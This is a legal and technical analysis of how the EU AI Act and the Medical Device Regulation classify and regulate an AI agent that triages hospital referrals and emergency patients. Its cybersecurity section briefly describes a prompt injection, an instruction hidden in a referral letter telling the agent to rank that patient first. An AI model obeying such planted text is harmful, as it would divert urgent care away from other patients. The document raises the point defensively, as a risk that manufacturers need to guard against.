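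In the European Commission's examples, software that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk, even if it performs no clinical assessment or diagnosis. So is a chatbot that judges the severity and urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service. Software that schedules medical appointments falls outside point 5(d) because it does not deal with life-threatening emergencies, and so does software that estimates healing times to plan hospital beds.

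The Commission limits both triage examples to tools that make no clinical assessment, presumably to leave devices to the product route. But it is hard to see how a tool could rank emergency patients by urgency without assessing them clinically, unless it only sorts them by urgency levels a nurse has already assigned. The crisis chatbot, which works out severity from what a distressed person writes, looks very much like a medical device. Most useful emergency triage tools will therefore fall under both routes.

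Point 5(d) covers only emergencies. The example agent ranked the man with weight loss and anaemia as urgent, but he was referred by letter and was waiting for a clinic appointment. An agent that handles only referrals like his probably falls outside this point, but one that also ranks patients arriving at the emergency department falls under it.

### Access to public healthcare

Point 5(a) lists AI used by or on behalf of public authorities to assess people's eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those services. The European Commission follows the Court of Justice's concept of a public authority, which includes bodies that the state has set up under public law and other bodies that provide public services and hold special powers for that purpose. Many public hospitals could meet that description, and a private clinic may be acting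 on an authority's behalf if the authority has delegated the work to it.

It is unsettled whether ranking referrals counts as evaluating eligibility. The best argument that it does comes from a European Commission example, a system that allocates limited home-care hours among people already entitled to them. The system affects only who gets help first, but the Commission still considers it high-risk because it materially influences access to care. A public hospital's waiting list works in much the same way.

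Point 5(a) concerns eligibility for services and granting or withdrawing them. A referred patient usually already has a right to be seen, and the agent judges how long they can safely wait. None of the Commission's examples is a hospital waiting list. The manufacturer of an agent that only puts referrals in order could therefore reasonably argue that point 5(a) doesn't apply, though with some risk. But an agent that sends a referral back because the patient doesn't meet the clinic's criteria is evaluating eligibility in the ordinary sense, and its manufacturer should assume that point 5(a) applies.

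### Voices and heartbeats

A triage agent can also fall under point 1 of Annex III, on biometrics, which manufacturers may overlook. Osborne Clarke points to a draft example in which AI records how patients walk, infers their health and sorts them into early and advanced stages of disease. The Commission treats this as biometric categorisation, and it counts heartbeats and electrocardiograms as biometric data. An agent that uses an electrocardiogram to assign a patient to an urgency group could arguably fall under the same point.

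The European Commission counts voice as biometric data and regards emotion recognition for medical reasons as permitted but high-risk. A telephone follow-up agent that detects distress in a patient's voice would therefore be high-risk under Annex III, even if it never ranks patients. The same agent working by chat would not be high-risk on this ground, because inferring emotions from typed text doesn't involve biometric data.

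### The exemptions and their limit

Article 6(3) lets a manufacturer exempt a system that falls within Annex III if the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that someone has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
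- It prepares for an assessment that Annex III covers.

These exemptions apply only to the listed-use route. A device that is high-risk under the product route stays high-risk, however modest its task.

Even within Annex III, the four conditions for exemption are of little use for triage. A system that profiles people can never be exempt, and profiling means any automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as health. Ranking a patient's urgency from their record is profiling. The European Commission also wants the four conditions read narrowly. It accepts that filing documents into fixed categories is procedural, but not that scoring or ranking them is. In its view, a tool that gives a specific recommendation on a case goes beyond preparing for an assessment.

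The tools that can still be exempt from high-risk status mostly handle the paperwork around a decision. The European Commission would exempt software that translates applications for public services. It would also exempt software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, if the official has to review the reports as well. In a hospital, a tool that sorts incoming letters by specialty might be exempt for the same reason, as long as it doesn't also decide which letter someone should read first.

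The manufacturer makes this assessment itself, writes it down before sale and registers the system in an EU database. The July amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. An authority can later overrule the manufacturer, and can fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. A hospital can check the database to see whether its supplier has claimed an exemption.

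The European Commission holds that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Such involvement can serve only as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory. By contrast, COCIR has proposed that a professional's oversight should lower a device's class under the MDR. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, so a manufacturer that adds a confirm button for clinicians meets part of that requirement, but the system remains high-risk.

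### Dates and duties that depend on the route

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for products. The July amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards were late.

Three duties come only with Annex III:

- **Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27).** Before first use, a hospital that is a public body or provides public services must set out how it will use the system, which groups of people it affects, what harm they might suffer and how staff will oversee it. Since July 2026 it can refer to its data protection impact assessment where the two overlap.
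- **Registration (Article 49).** The manufacturer enters itself and the system in the EU database, and a public authority that uses the system registers its use.
- **Right to an explanation (Article 86).** A patient can ask the hospital to explain the system's role in a decision, and the main elements of that decision, if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

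The amendment explicitly postpones the classification rules and the impact assessment. It does not postpone the parts of the Act that contain registration and the right to an explanation, but both depend on Article 6 classing the system as high-risk, so in practice they should also start to apply on 2 December 2027.

| Function | Route | High-risk rules apply from | Three Annex III duties |
|---|---|---|---|
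| Booking by an urgency level that staff set, as a separate product | None | Do not apply | No |
| Ranking outpatient referrals | Product route, and possibly point 5(a) at a public hospital | 2 August 2028, or 2 December 2027 if point 5(a) applies | Only if point 5(a) applies |
| Ranking emergency patients | Product route and point 5(d) | Probably 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Choosing and ordering tests | Product route | 2 August 2028 | No |

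The table takes each function separately and assumes that the clinical ones are devices in class IIa or above.

### An emergency triage tool under both routes

An agent might read patients' complaints and vital signs on arrival at an emergency department and assign each patient a place in the queue. This agent is a device, probably in class IIb, so the product route applies. It also ranks emergency patients, a use listed in point 5(d), and no exemption is available because it profiles them.

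The amendment adds a paragraph to Article 43(3) for systems that fall under both a Section A law and Annex III. Their manufacturers must follow the Section A law's procedure. For this agent, that is the MDR's conformity assessment, in which a notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements. Without the device route, a triage tool under point 5(d) of Annex III would need only an internal check by its manufacturer.

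No article gives an application date specifically for a system that is high-risk under both routes, but the wording favours the earlier date, 2 December 2027. Article 113 sets that date for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2) and Annex III, which include this agent even though it is also high-risk under Article 6(1). The new paragraph in Article 43(3) is also written on the assumption that one product can belong to both groups. Osborne Clarke reads the draft this way for triage tools and describes the two routes as running concurrently.

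The case for 2 August 2028 rests mostly on the draft. In it, the European Commission writes that Article 6(2) applies where Article 6(1) does not, and it assigns triage systems that are not devices to point 5(d). On that reading, Annex III is a fallback and the later date governs. However, the Commission also writes that emergency tools which are devices "shall also" be high-risk under Article 6(1), which suggests both routes. There is also a practical argument for the later date, since under the earlier one notified bodies would have to check emergency triage tools against the AI Act eight months before they had to check other devices.

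The law as it stands better supports the earlier date, and a manufacturer that plans for August 2028 is relying on a few sentences in a non-binding draft. It would do well to get a written answer from its national authority or from the Commission's service desk for such questions. The date also determines which products count as already on the market and so keep some protection from the new rules. If the fallback reading prevailed, the hospital might not have to do the impact assessment, because Article 27 refers to systems under Article 6(2). Registration and the right to an explanation would probably still apply, since those articles refer to systems listed in Annex III.

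### Whether one high-risk function makes the whole agent high-risk

An agent like the working example is very probably high-risk. Where several AI systems jointly influence a decision about a person, the European Commission would assess them as a single system, including agentic AI whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A module that could claim an exemption on its own loses it when it is part of such a combination. The example agent runs all its functions on one model. If it handles emergency patients, the earlier date for triage also applies to test ordering, and the booking function becomes subject to rules that would not apply to it alone.

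Splitting the agent into modules is less effective under the AI Act than under the MDR. MDCG lets a manufacturer keep booking outside device law if the boundary is clear. The Commission goes further and requires that the booking part be genuinely separable, that the manufacturer put it into service independently, and that it not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A booking component that receives an "urgent" ranking from the triage component and finds a slot for tomorrow arguably does contribute, because the ranking doesn't affect the patient until somebody acts on it.

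A manufacturer could cite one of the draft's banking examples to argue that the booking component is not high-risk, but the two cases differ. In the example, the European Commission accepts that a bank's model for calculating its own capital needs may use a customer's credit score without becoming high-risk, provided a separate system produces the score. That model makes no decisions about the customer, whereas the booking component decides when the patient sees a doctor. A safer option is for the triage product to pass its ranking to an appointment system supplied by another company.

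The Commission's rule on combined systems appears in the draft's chapter on Annex III, and the chapter on products has no equivalent. For an agent that handles only outpatient referrals and is not covered by point 5(a), the boundary of the certified device should therefore determine which parts are high-risk, and a properly separate booking module can probably stay outside it. Read literally, another paragraph of the draft would make the exemptions unavailable to any component of an agentic system, whatever it does. That looks like loose drafting and is one of the things the final version should fix.

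A vendor can also make an otherwise low-risk agent high-risk by describing it too broadly. If a company markets its product for almost any hospital task and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are foreseeable and the product is capable of them. As under the MDR, a disclaimer in the small print does not override the sales material. This risk is especially high for agents built on general-purpose models. A company that sells such an agent only for booking should state in the manual, contract and brochure that it does not prioritise patients, and should avoid demonstrating it on a batch of referral letters.

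## Meeting both sets of requirements, and where they pull apart

An agent that is both a medical device and a high-risk AI system has to meet the requirements of both the MDR and the AI Act. The MDR sets out its safety and performance requirements in Annex I and has further rules on clinical evidence. The AI Act's requirements are in Articles 8 to 15, and Article 17 adds a quality management system. In the joint FAQ, MDCG answers 36 questions for manufacturers about the two laws and finds them complementary on almost every topic. It strongly encourages manufacturers to use Article 8(2) of the AI Act, which lets them combine the AI Act's tests, reports and documents with those they already have for the MDR.

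The FAQ dates from June 2025, so its start dates for the high-risk rules are out of date, but its comparison of the requirements is less outdated. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows few changes of substance in Articles 8 to 15. The main change moved the rule on using sensitive data to test for bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a.

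Complaints about double regulation often mix up duplication, addition and tension. Duplication means presenting the same evidence in two forms, which the manufacturer can avoid by merging the paperwork. Addition means the AI Act requires something the MDR does not, such as a search for bias in training data, so merging the paperwork does not reduce the work. Tension, which is much rarer, means that complying with one law makes it harder to comply with the other.

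### The requirements side by side

| Requirement | Does the MDR cover it? | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | In part | Risks to fundamental rights, and attention to children and vulnerable groups |
| Data governance | In part | Origin and preparation of training data, and a search for bias |
| Technical documentation | Almost entirely | Data practices, key design choices, computing resources |
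| Transparency | In part | Accuracy figures, results for particular groups, notice that people are dealing with AI |
| Accuracy and robustness | Largely | Metrics and thresholds set before testing, published in the instructions |
| Cybersecurity | In part | Protection against attacks on the model and its data |
| Quality management | Almost entirely | Procedures for managing data |
| Clinical evaluation | Entirely | A check that the system respects fundamental rights |
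| Human oversight | In part, through safe design | An explicit duty to design for it |
| Automatic logs of what the system did | Silent | Logging over the system's lifetime |

### Risk management

Both laws describe risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that lasts for the product's whole life, and they require many of the same steps. Under either law, the manufacturer identifies what could go wrong in normal use and foreseeable misuse, estimates how likely and how serious each risk is, reduces the risks, and revises its estimates using experience from the market. Article 9(10) of the AI Act lets a manufacturer carry out these steps within its existing MDR risk management process.

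The main risks the AI Act adds are those to fundamental rights. If the agent opens a patient's psychiatric notes to book an eye appointment, an ordinary device risk file would probably leave this out, because the booking is correct and the patient's health does not suffer. The AI Act requires the manufacturer to consider it because it intrudes on the patient's privacy. The Act also covers misuse that arises from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". For example, a hospital might connect the agent to another company's letter-writing assistant, whose summaries omit symptoms.

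In one respect the MDR goes further than the AI Act. It requires all known and foreseeable risks to be as low as possible and acceptable when weighed against the benefits, while Article 9(3) of the AI Act covers only risks that the manufacturer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A manufacturer therefore does better to start from its MDR risk file and add risks to fundamental rights than to build a new file from Article 9.

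### Data

The MDR mainly covers the clinical data used to show whether a device works. These data must be reliable and represent the device's intended patients. The AI Act also covers the data used to develop the system, which it divides into three sets. Training data are used to fit the model's parameters, validation data to tune it, and testing data to check it independently before sale.

Much of the work on testing data is the same under both laws, so one well-designed test set can serve both. MDCG expects the data to reflect patients' age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition, as well as the setting in which staff will use the device. The AI Act adds requirements about where the data came from, why they were first collected, how they were labelled, what assumptions the manufacturer made and what is missing. The labels matter a great deal for triage. If past doctors tended to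 rank one group's referrals too low, an agent trained on those rankings will repeat the error, and a test against the same rankings will score it as correct.

A general-purpose language model makes this harder, because the agent's manufacturer did not train it and cannot describe its training data in detail. Under Article 10(6), the data rules apply only to testing data when a manufacturer develops a system without training a model. It is unclear whether this covers a company that writes instructions and tools around a model it has bought, because the company trains nothing but its system depends on a trained model. The safest course is to document fully the data the company itself uses for testing and any extra training, and to get what information it can from the supplier. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on the information and technical access the supplier will provide, and the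 exception for open-source components does not extend to general-purpose models.

MDCG expects to work out how the data rules apply to devices only after the Commission has issued general guidelines on Article 10.

### Documentation and quality management

Duplication is most obvious in the paperwork. Article 11(2) of the AI Act addresses this by requiring a single set of technical documentation for a product under both laws. A device manufacturer already describes its software's architecture, data processing and risk controls, and adds sections on data governance, design choices and the computing power used. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, but only for the part of the documentation that the AI Act requires.

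Article 17 of the AI Act lists thirteen aspects of a quality management system, from a compliance strategy to an accountability framework for staff. A device manufacturer will already have procedures for most of them, including design control, testing, risk management and incident reporting. It may lack a procedure for collecting, labelling, filtering, storing and deleting data. Article 17(3) lets it add this to its MDR quality management system instead of running a second one.

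Recital 37 of the July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), states that the AI Act complements product laws such as the MDR "without duplicating them". But recital 5 lists minimising duplication among the reasons for letting the Commission limit AI Act requirements that those laws already cover. Recital 5, which implies that some duplication exists, is closer to what a manufacturer will find in practice. The Commission must publish guidelines on combining the procedures by 1 August 2027, a year before the high-risk rules reach most devices.

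### Transparency

Under the MDR, the instructions for use explain what the device is for, how it works, its limits and the remaining risks. The AI Act requires more detail, including how accurate the system is and by which measure, what could make it less accurate, what input it expects, and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of patients. A triage manual that reports only "high accuracy" would fall short. It should give the share of urgent referrals that the agent ranked as routine in testing, and the hospital can then judge whether its own referrals resemble those in the test.

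The manufacturer must also design any agent that talks directly to people, such as patients, so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. MDCG stresses that this duty applies in every risk class. It therefore also covers a telephone booking agent that is neither a medical device nor high-risk.

Under the MDR, "traceability" means following a device through the supply chain by its unique identifier, while under the AI Act it mostly means reconstructing what the system did from its logs. A supplier that offers "full traceability" may have only one of the two.

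### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The MDR requires a device to perform as its manufacturer intends, and the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so the same test can often show that a device meets both requirements. The AI Act also requires the manufacturer to choose its metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing. This stops manufacturers from picking the measure on which their product did best after seeing the results.

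Robustness means that the system copes with errors and faults, including those from other systems. If the appointment system times out after the agent has sent a booking, the agent may assume that the booking succeeded and close the referral. Testing the ranking alone would not reveal this, so the manufacturer also has to test what the agent does when its tools fail or return wrong results.

Both laws require protection against unauthorised access. The AI Act also requires protection against attacks on the model itself, such as corrupting its training data or feeding it inputs designed to cause a mistake. A language model that reads referral letters is exposed to such inputs, since someone could hide an instruction in a letter telling the agent to rank the patient first. For many other digital products, compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of such products,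 also counts towards the AI Act's cybersecurity rules. MDCG notes that the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices, so the maker of a clinical agent cannot use it this way.

### Clinical evaluation

The AI Act does not require a clinical evaluation. An agent might satisfy the AI Act's accuracy rules by ranking nearly all test letters as specialists would, but the MDR would still require evidence of clinical benefit, such as urgent patients being seen sooner.

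One study can still provide evidence for both laws. MDCG treats a clinical investigation under the MDR as real-world testing under the AI Act, and the AI Act permits this testing if it follows the MDR's rules. For the AI Act, the study would also test the agent against accuracy thresholds, assess the quality of oversight and check that the agent does not infringe fundamental rights. Planning these from the start should cost much less than running a second study, particularly if the study needs results for groups that make up a small share of patients.

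### Agents that hospitals build for themselves

According to MDCG, a device that a hospital makes and uses only in-house under Article 5(5) of the MDR is not high-risk under the AI Act, because no notified body assesses it. The hospital would then mainly have to meet the MDR's conditions, which include publicly declaring that the device meets the safety and performance requirements and giving reasons for any it does not fully meet.

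But MDCG's reasoning covers only the product route. If a hospital builds its own agent to rank emergency patients, that use is still on the Annex III list, so on the wording of the Act the agent would have to meet all the high-risk requirements. MDCG does not mention this in its answer. The two groups have promised more guidance on in-house AI.

### Acceptable risk and the lowest possible risk

The MDR appears to demand more than the AI Act. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, while the AI Act requires the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all controls, to be acceptable. On this comparison alone, a risk file could satisfy the AI Act but not the MDR.

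Both laws require manufacturers to reduce risks and to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable, so they do not conflict on this point. Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the MDR, requires the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard and overall. Article 9 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible. Both laws put safe design first, then protective measures, then information and training.

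A smaller difference is that the MDR defines "as far as possible" to mean without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio, and Article 9 of the AI Act has no such definition. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 referrals in a week, of which 50 are urgent, and has 150 urgent slots. The agent's normal setting marks 150 referrals as urgent and misses 5 of the 50, so 45 urgent patients are seen that week. A more sensitive setting misses only 2 but marks 400 as urgent. If the hospital fills its slots from those 400 at random, only about 18 of the 48 urgent patients found are seen that week. The more sensitive setting is technically feasible and reduces misses, but it leaves patients worse off.

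The AI Act does not force the manufacturer to choose that setting, because the manufacturer must still judge the overall residual risk, which has gone up, and Article 9(4) calls for an appropriate balance between measures. The manufacturer should put this calculation in the risk file, since it can use the benefit-risk argument it needs for the MDR to explain to an AI Act assessor why it did not reduce the misses further.

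### A narrow purpose and an open-ended agent

A language model can do far more than the intended purpose its manufacturer has evidence for as an agent. This does not put the AI Act and medical device law in conflict, because under both, data, accuracy and testing are judged against the intended purpose, and the risk file must cover foreseeable misuse.

The manufacturer can limit the agent's tools and also block any request outside the agent's purpose with a separate check that does not rely on the model's judgement. If the manufacturer chose a broad purpose such as "supports clinical workflows" for flexibility, it would need evidence for every workflow that purpose might cover.

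Hospitals can also widen an agent's intended purpose. Under Article 16 of the MDR, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. Suppose the manufacturer intended the agent for adults, and a hospital adds a line to the agent's instructions telling it to rank children's referrals too. The hospital has probably become the manufacturer of that version under the MDR and its provider under the AI Act. The original company would then have to give the hospital technical documentation and access.

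### Detailed records and data minimisation

The AI Act and the MDR both require extensive records, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need. If these requirements conflict, both product laws defer to the GDPR. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from two exceptions. Article 110 of the MDR also applies data protection law, although the original text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, still cites the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced.

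For everyday records, good design can resolve most of the conflict. The AI Act requires logs of events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, not a copy of everything the agent reads. The agent could log the letter's identifier and version, the ranking, the main reasons and each action it took, while the letter itself stays in the patient record. The version number matters because a family doctor may later send a corrected letter, which an investigator could otherwise mistake for the one the agent read.

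Bias testing is harder to reconcile with privacy. Checking whether the agent ranks patients of one ethnic origin too low requires knowing the patients' origin, which is among the most protected kinds of data under the GDPR. Article 4a lets manufacturers use such data when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. But they may not pass the data to other parties, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

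The ban on passing data on is awkward because the hospital holds the patient data but the manufacturer needs the test result. Since July 2026, deployers of high-risk systems have also been allowed to process sensitive data for this purpose under the same conditions. A hospital could therefore run the test on its own computers and send the manufacturer only the totals for each group.

Deletion causes a more lasting problem. When the manufacturer changes the model, it has to look for bias again, but the data from the last test may be gone. It can keep the test design and results and ask hospitals to repeat the test on new patients, which is slower and more expensive but still possible. The remaining conflict is within the AI Act, which requires both continuing checks and early deletion, and it has little to do with the MDR.

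### Fixed evidence and a changing model

Clinical evidence applies to the version of the agent that the manufacturer studied. If the agent's language model changes, the evidence may no longer apply, and nobody can tell how much the agent has changed without testing it again. Of the four candidates, this one holds up best.

In principle, the AI Act lets manufacturers of systems that continue to learn after sale describe certain changes in advance and have them assessed together with the product. The changes then do not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. MDCG concludes that such changes should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either. That is a generous reading, because it applies an AI Act concept to the MDR.

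The solution also fits the example agent poorly. Its model changes when the supplier replaces it, perhaps on a date the manufacturer did not choose, rather than by learning from the hospital's patients. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes the manufacturer planned in the first assessment, so a planned replacement might not count as one. But MDCG wants planned changes to be clearly specified, and nobody can specify the performance of a model that does not exist yet. At most, the manufacturer can specify the test a successor has to pass, with the same thresholds and the same limits for each group of patients. It is an open question whether a notified body would accept a test in place of a description of the change.

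The manufacturer could avoid the issue by contracting with the supplier to keep one version available for several years. But under both laws, manufacturers are expected to take account of the state of the art, and if a newer model misses fewer urgent referrals, keeping the old one means accepting avoidable risk. Switching makes the existing clinical evidence out of date. The manufacturer has to decide how much better the new model must be to justify a new study, and neither law gives a figure.

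### One entry in a joint risk file

A single entry shows how much the work required by the two laws overlaps. In it, the agent ranks an urgent referral as routine, as it might have done with the man who had weight loss and anaemia. The entry's numbers are invented for illustration.

| Field | Entry | Evidence for the MDR | Evidence for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent ranks an urgent referral as routine. The patient waits months, and a cancer may spread. | Clinical assessment of how much harm the delay does | The same assessment, plus any effect on equal access to care |
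| Cause | The letter mentions weight loss only in passing; a scanned page is unreadable; the doctor writes in a second language; past rankings used as labels were wrong; an update changed the model. | Software tests and an analysis of each missed case | Records of how people chose and labelled the data; tests with damaged and manipulated letters |
| Affected groups | Patients with unusual symptoms, patients whose letters are short or in poor Dutch, and children if the purpose includes them | Results that represent the whole intended population | A search for bias, with results for each group |
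| Control | Fixed rules send alarming combinations of symptoms to the urgent queue. Unreadable letters go to a person. Staff re-read a sample of routine letters. The instructions state the miss rate. | Proof that each control works, in the order that the MDR prescribes | The same proof, plus a description of the human oversight |
| Remaining risk | Urgent letters that neither the model nor the rules recognise | Comparison with the benefit and with today's practice | A judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk to rights |

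Before testing, the manufacturer decides that it must be 95% confident that the agent misses fewer than 5% of urgent referrals. Specialists then read a set of letters without seeing the agent's rankings and identify 400 as urgent. The agent ranked 10 of these (2.5%) as routine. Allowing for chance, the true miss rate is probably between 1.4% and 4.5%, so the agent passes.

The agent missed urgent letters more often when the doctor was writing in a second language, which the overall figure does not show. Of the 400 urgent letters, 40 came from these doctors, and the agent missed 4 of those 40, or 10%. It missed 6 of the other 360, or 1.7%. With only 40 letters, the true rate for the smaller group could be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. To estimate a rate of around 10% to within three percentage points, the manufacturer would need about 380 urgent letters from that group, more than nine times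 as many as it has. Both laws give the manufacturer a reason to collect them, but an assessor who looked only at the overall result would not know to ask for them.

The manufacturer then adds its controls, including a fixed rule that treats unexplained weight loss together with anaemia as urgent. That rule would have caught the man's referral whatever the model's output. Suppose the rules would have caught 6 of the 10 missed letters, leaving 4, or 1%. That figure is too optimistic, because the manufacturer wrote the rules after studying those letters. In the AI Act's terms, the letters have become validation data, and a fair estimate needs new testing data.

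To judge the remaining risk, the manufacturer also needs to know what share of urgent referrals doctors miss when they rank them today. If doctors miss 4%, an agent that misses 1% is a clear benefit. If they miss 0.5%, the manufacturer would have to show that faster ranking makes up for the extra misses, which would be hard to argue for cancer.

If the manufacturer cannot collect enough letters written in a second language, it can exclude such letters from automatic ranking and have a clinician read each one. This removes the untested risk, but those patients may wait longer for a ranking than everyone else. In the same entry, the manufacturer has to record that delay as a new risk to their health and to their equal access to care.

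## Getting through conformity assessment when notified bodies are scarce

For an agent in class IIa or above, the AI Act has a notified body assess compliance with both the MDR and the AI Act in one procedure. Many notified bodies can do the MDR assessment, but very few, if any, are designated to do the AI Act assessment.

### One assessment for two laws

Under the amended Article 43(3), the manufacturer of an AI medical device must follow the MDR's conformity assessment. As part of that assessment, the notified body checks compliance with the AI Act's high-risk requirements and assesses the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The manufacturer then signs one declaration of conformity for both laws. Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, stresses that the July 2026 amendment did not change this format.

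Nearly all manufacturers use the route in Annex IX of the MDR, which accounts for about 94% of the certificates in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a Commission-funded survey of every notified body. Under Annex IX, the notified body audits the quality management system and reads the technical documentation. For class III devices, it reads the documentation for each product and issues a separate product certificate. For software in class IIa or IIb, it reads the documentation for a sample of the company's devices and issues only the quality system certificate. If the agent is the company's only product, it is the sample, so the body still reads a class IIb agent's documentation in full.

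### What the assessor can ask to see

Annex VII of the AI Act sets out the full outside assessment for systems that don't fall under another product law. Article 43(3) applies parts of it to medical devices:

- **Point 3:** the manufacturer applies for an assessment of its quality management system, lists the AI systems that the quality system covers, and reports planned changes to either.
- **Point 4.3:** where relevant, the body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary by remote connection, but only as far as its task requires.
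- **Point 4.4:** the body can ask for more evidence or more tests. If the manufacturer's tests do not satisfy it, the body carries out its own.
- **Point 4.5:** as a last resort, and after a reasoned request, the body gets access to the trained model and its parameters.
- **Point 4.6, fifth paragraph:** if the training data fail the requirements, the manufacturer has to retrain the system before it applies again.
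- **Point 5:** after certification, the body audits the quality system periodically and may test the AI system again.

The MDR already lets a notified body ask for further tests, so the AI Act mainly adds access to the data and the model. In the hypothetical test described earlier, the agent missed 4 of the 40 urgent letters from doctors writing in a second language. An assessor who doubted the overall result could ask for those 40 letters, or obtain a few hundred others and run them through the agent.

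The manufacturer may not be able to grant this access by itself, because the letters are part of patients' records and a hospital has to let the assessor see them. Access to data on patients' ethnic origin is even harder to arrange, because the ban on sharing them in Article 4a has no exception for notified bodies. The assessor could perhaps watch the hospital run the bias test, but the Act does not explicitly provide for this.

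The agent's manufacturer may never have seen the parameters of a model it bought from a supplier. Most assessors will probably prefer more testing to inspecting the parameters, which reveal little about how a large model ranks referral letters. But a manufacturer that leaves point 4.5 out of its written agreement with the supplier is relying on no assessor ever insisting on access. The retraining rule is also a problem for a manufacturer that only bought its model, because it would have to replace the model and would then lose much of its clinical evidence. A company that did its own extra training could repeat it with better data.

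The European Commission's original proposal for the amendment dropped the references to points 4.3 to 4.6, so notified bodies would have lost the power to examine medical device datasets. BSI (2026), a large notified body, objected that bias and gaps in the data might then go undetected. The final text restored the references.

### Which notified bodies may do the AI Act part

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, an MDR notified body can assess AI Act requirements only if its national authority also checked four conditions from Article 31 when designating it under the MDR. According to BSI, these concern independence, impartiality, integrity and competent staff. BSI considers the first three largely covered, because the MDR has similar rules. Staff competence is the problem, because authorities checked whether staff could assess medical devices, and most of those checks took place before the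 AI Act existed.

On a strict reading, most MDR bodies do not yet have the power. On a looser reading, a body with experienced software assessors meets the condition, and the authority's earlier approval is sufficient proof. BSI asked lawmakers to clarify what a body may do before it holds an AI Act designation. The final text keeps the condition and requires these bodies to *apply* for designation by 28 January 2028. It does not address whether a body may continue assessing if its application is still pending on 2 August 2028.

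Article 28(8) of the AI Act lets an organisation apply once, and be assessed once, for designation under both the AI Act and the product law, even if it already holds the MDR designation. This applies only where the product law "provides for such single application and unified assessment procedure", and the MDR does not. BSI points to Article 38(2) of the MDR, under which an application specifies the activities "as defined in this Regulation", meaning the MDR alone. Until lawmakers change the MDR, a notified body has to make a separate AI Act application.

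Article 29(4) still helps by letting a body reuse the documents and certificates from its MDR designation to speed up its AI Act designation. A body designated under several Section A laws, such as those on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, also needs only one AI Act designation for all of them. BSI wanted authorities to go further by treating the AI Act designation as an extension of scope and examining only the body's AI-specific skills.

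There seems to be no official count of bodies designated under the AI Act, and probably none can use that designation for medical devices. *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (March 2026), a position paper from the German medical technology association BVMed, said that both the bodies and the national authorities that would designate them were missing. After the political deal on the amendment in May, Team-NB wrote that designation could begin only once the EU and the member states had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. The Commission also plans guidelines on the competences of these bodies and how authorities should designate them, according to a list on IPEX, the information exchange of the EU's parliaments.

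A manufacturer choosing a notified body now should therefore ask whether the body accepts software, when it will apply under the AI Act, to which authority, and for which codes. The catch-all code that mentions agentic AI matters because a body that applies only for codes covering image analysis, for example, might later be unable to certify a triage agent.

### The state of the harmonised standards

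Since October 2026, manufacturers have had a harmonised standard for the quality management system. EN 18286:2026 (prEN 18286 in draft) came out in the summer (Dr. Datenschutz, *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, 2026). On 19 October the Commission announced that the EU's Official Journal had published a reference to it (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). A manufacturer that follows EN 18286 is therefore presumed to meet Article 17 of the AI Act, as far as the standard covers it.

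EN 18286 is separate from ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation. Many companies already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which may show an assessor that they have good practices but gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Most device makers will start from ISO 13485, the quality standard they already follow for the MDR, and add what EN 18286 requires for AI.

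The requirements for the product itself, such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, are further behind. When the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, it blamed both these delays and late national arrangements for conformity assessment. The amendment also tells the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards that would cover the AI Act and the product laws together, but it sets no date. The process for developing standards is also in dispute. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness from the organisations that write them.

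Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that does not apply them has to prove more. Annex IV of the AI Act requires it to describe in detail how it meets each requirement and to list any other standards it used. The Commission can also issue common specifications, which are binding technical rules that fill gaps in the standards and, like harmonised standards, carry a presumption of conformity.

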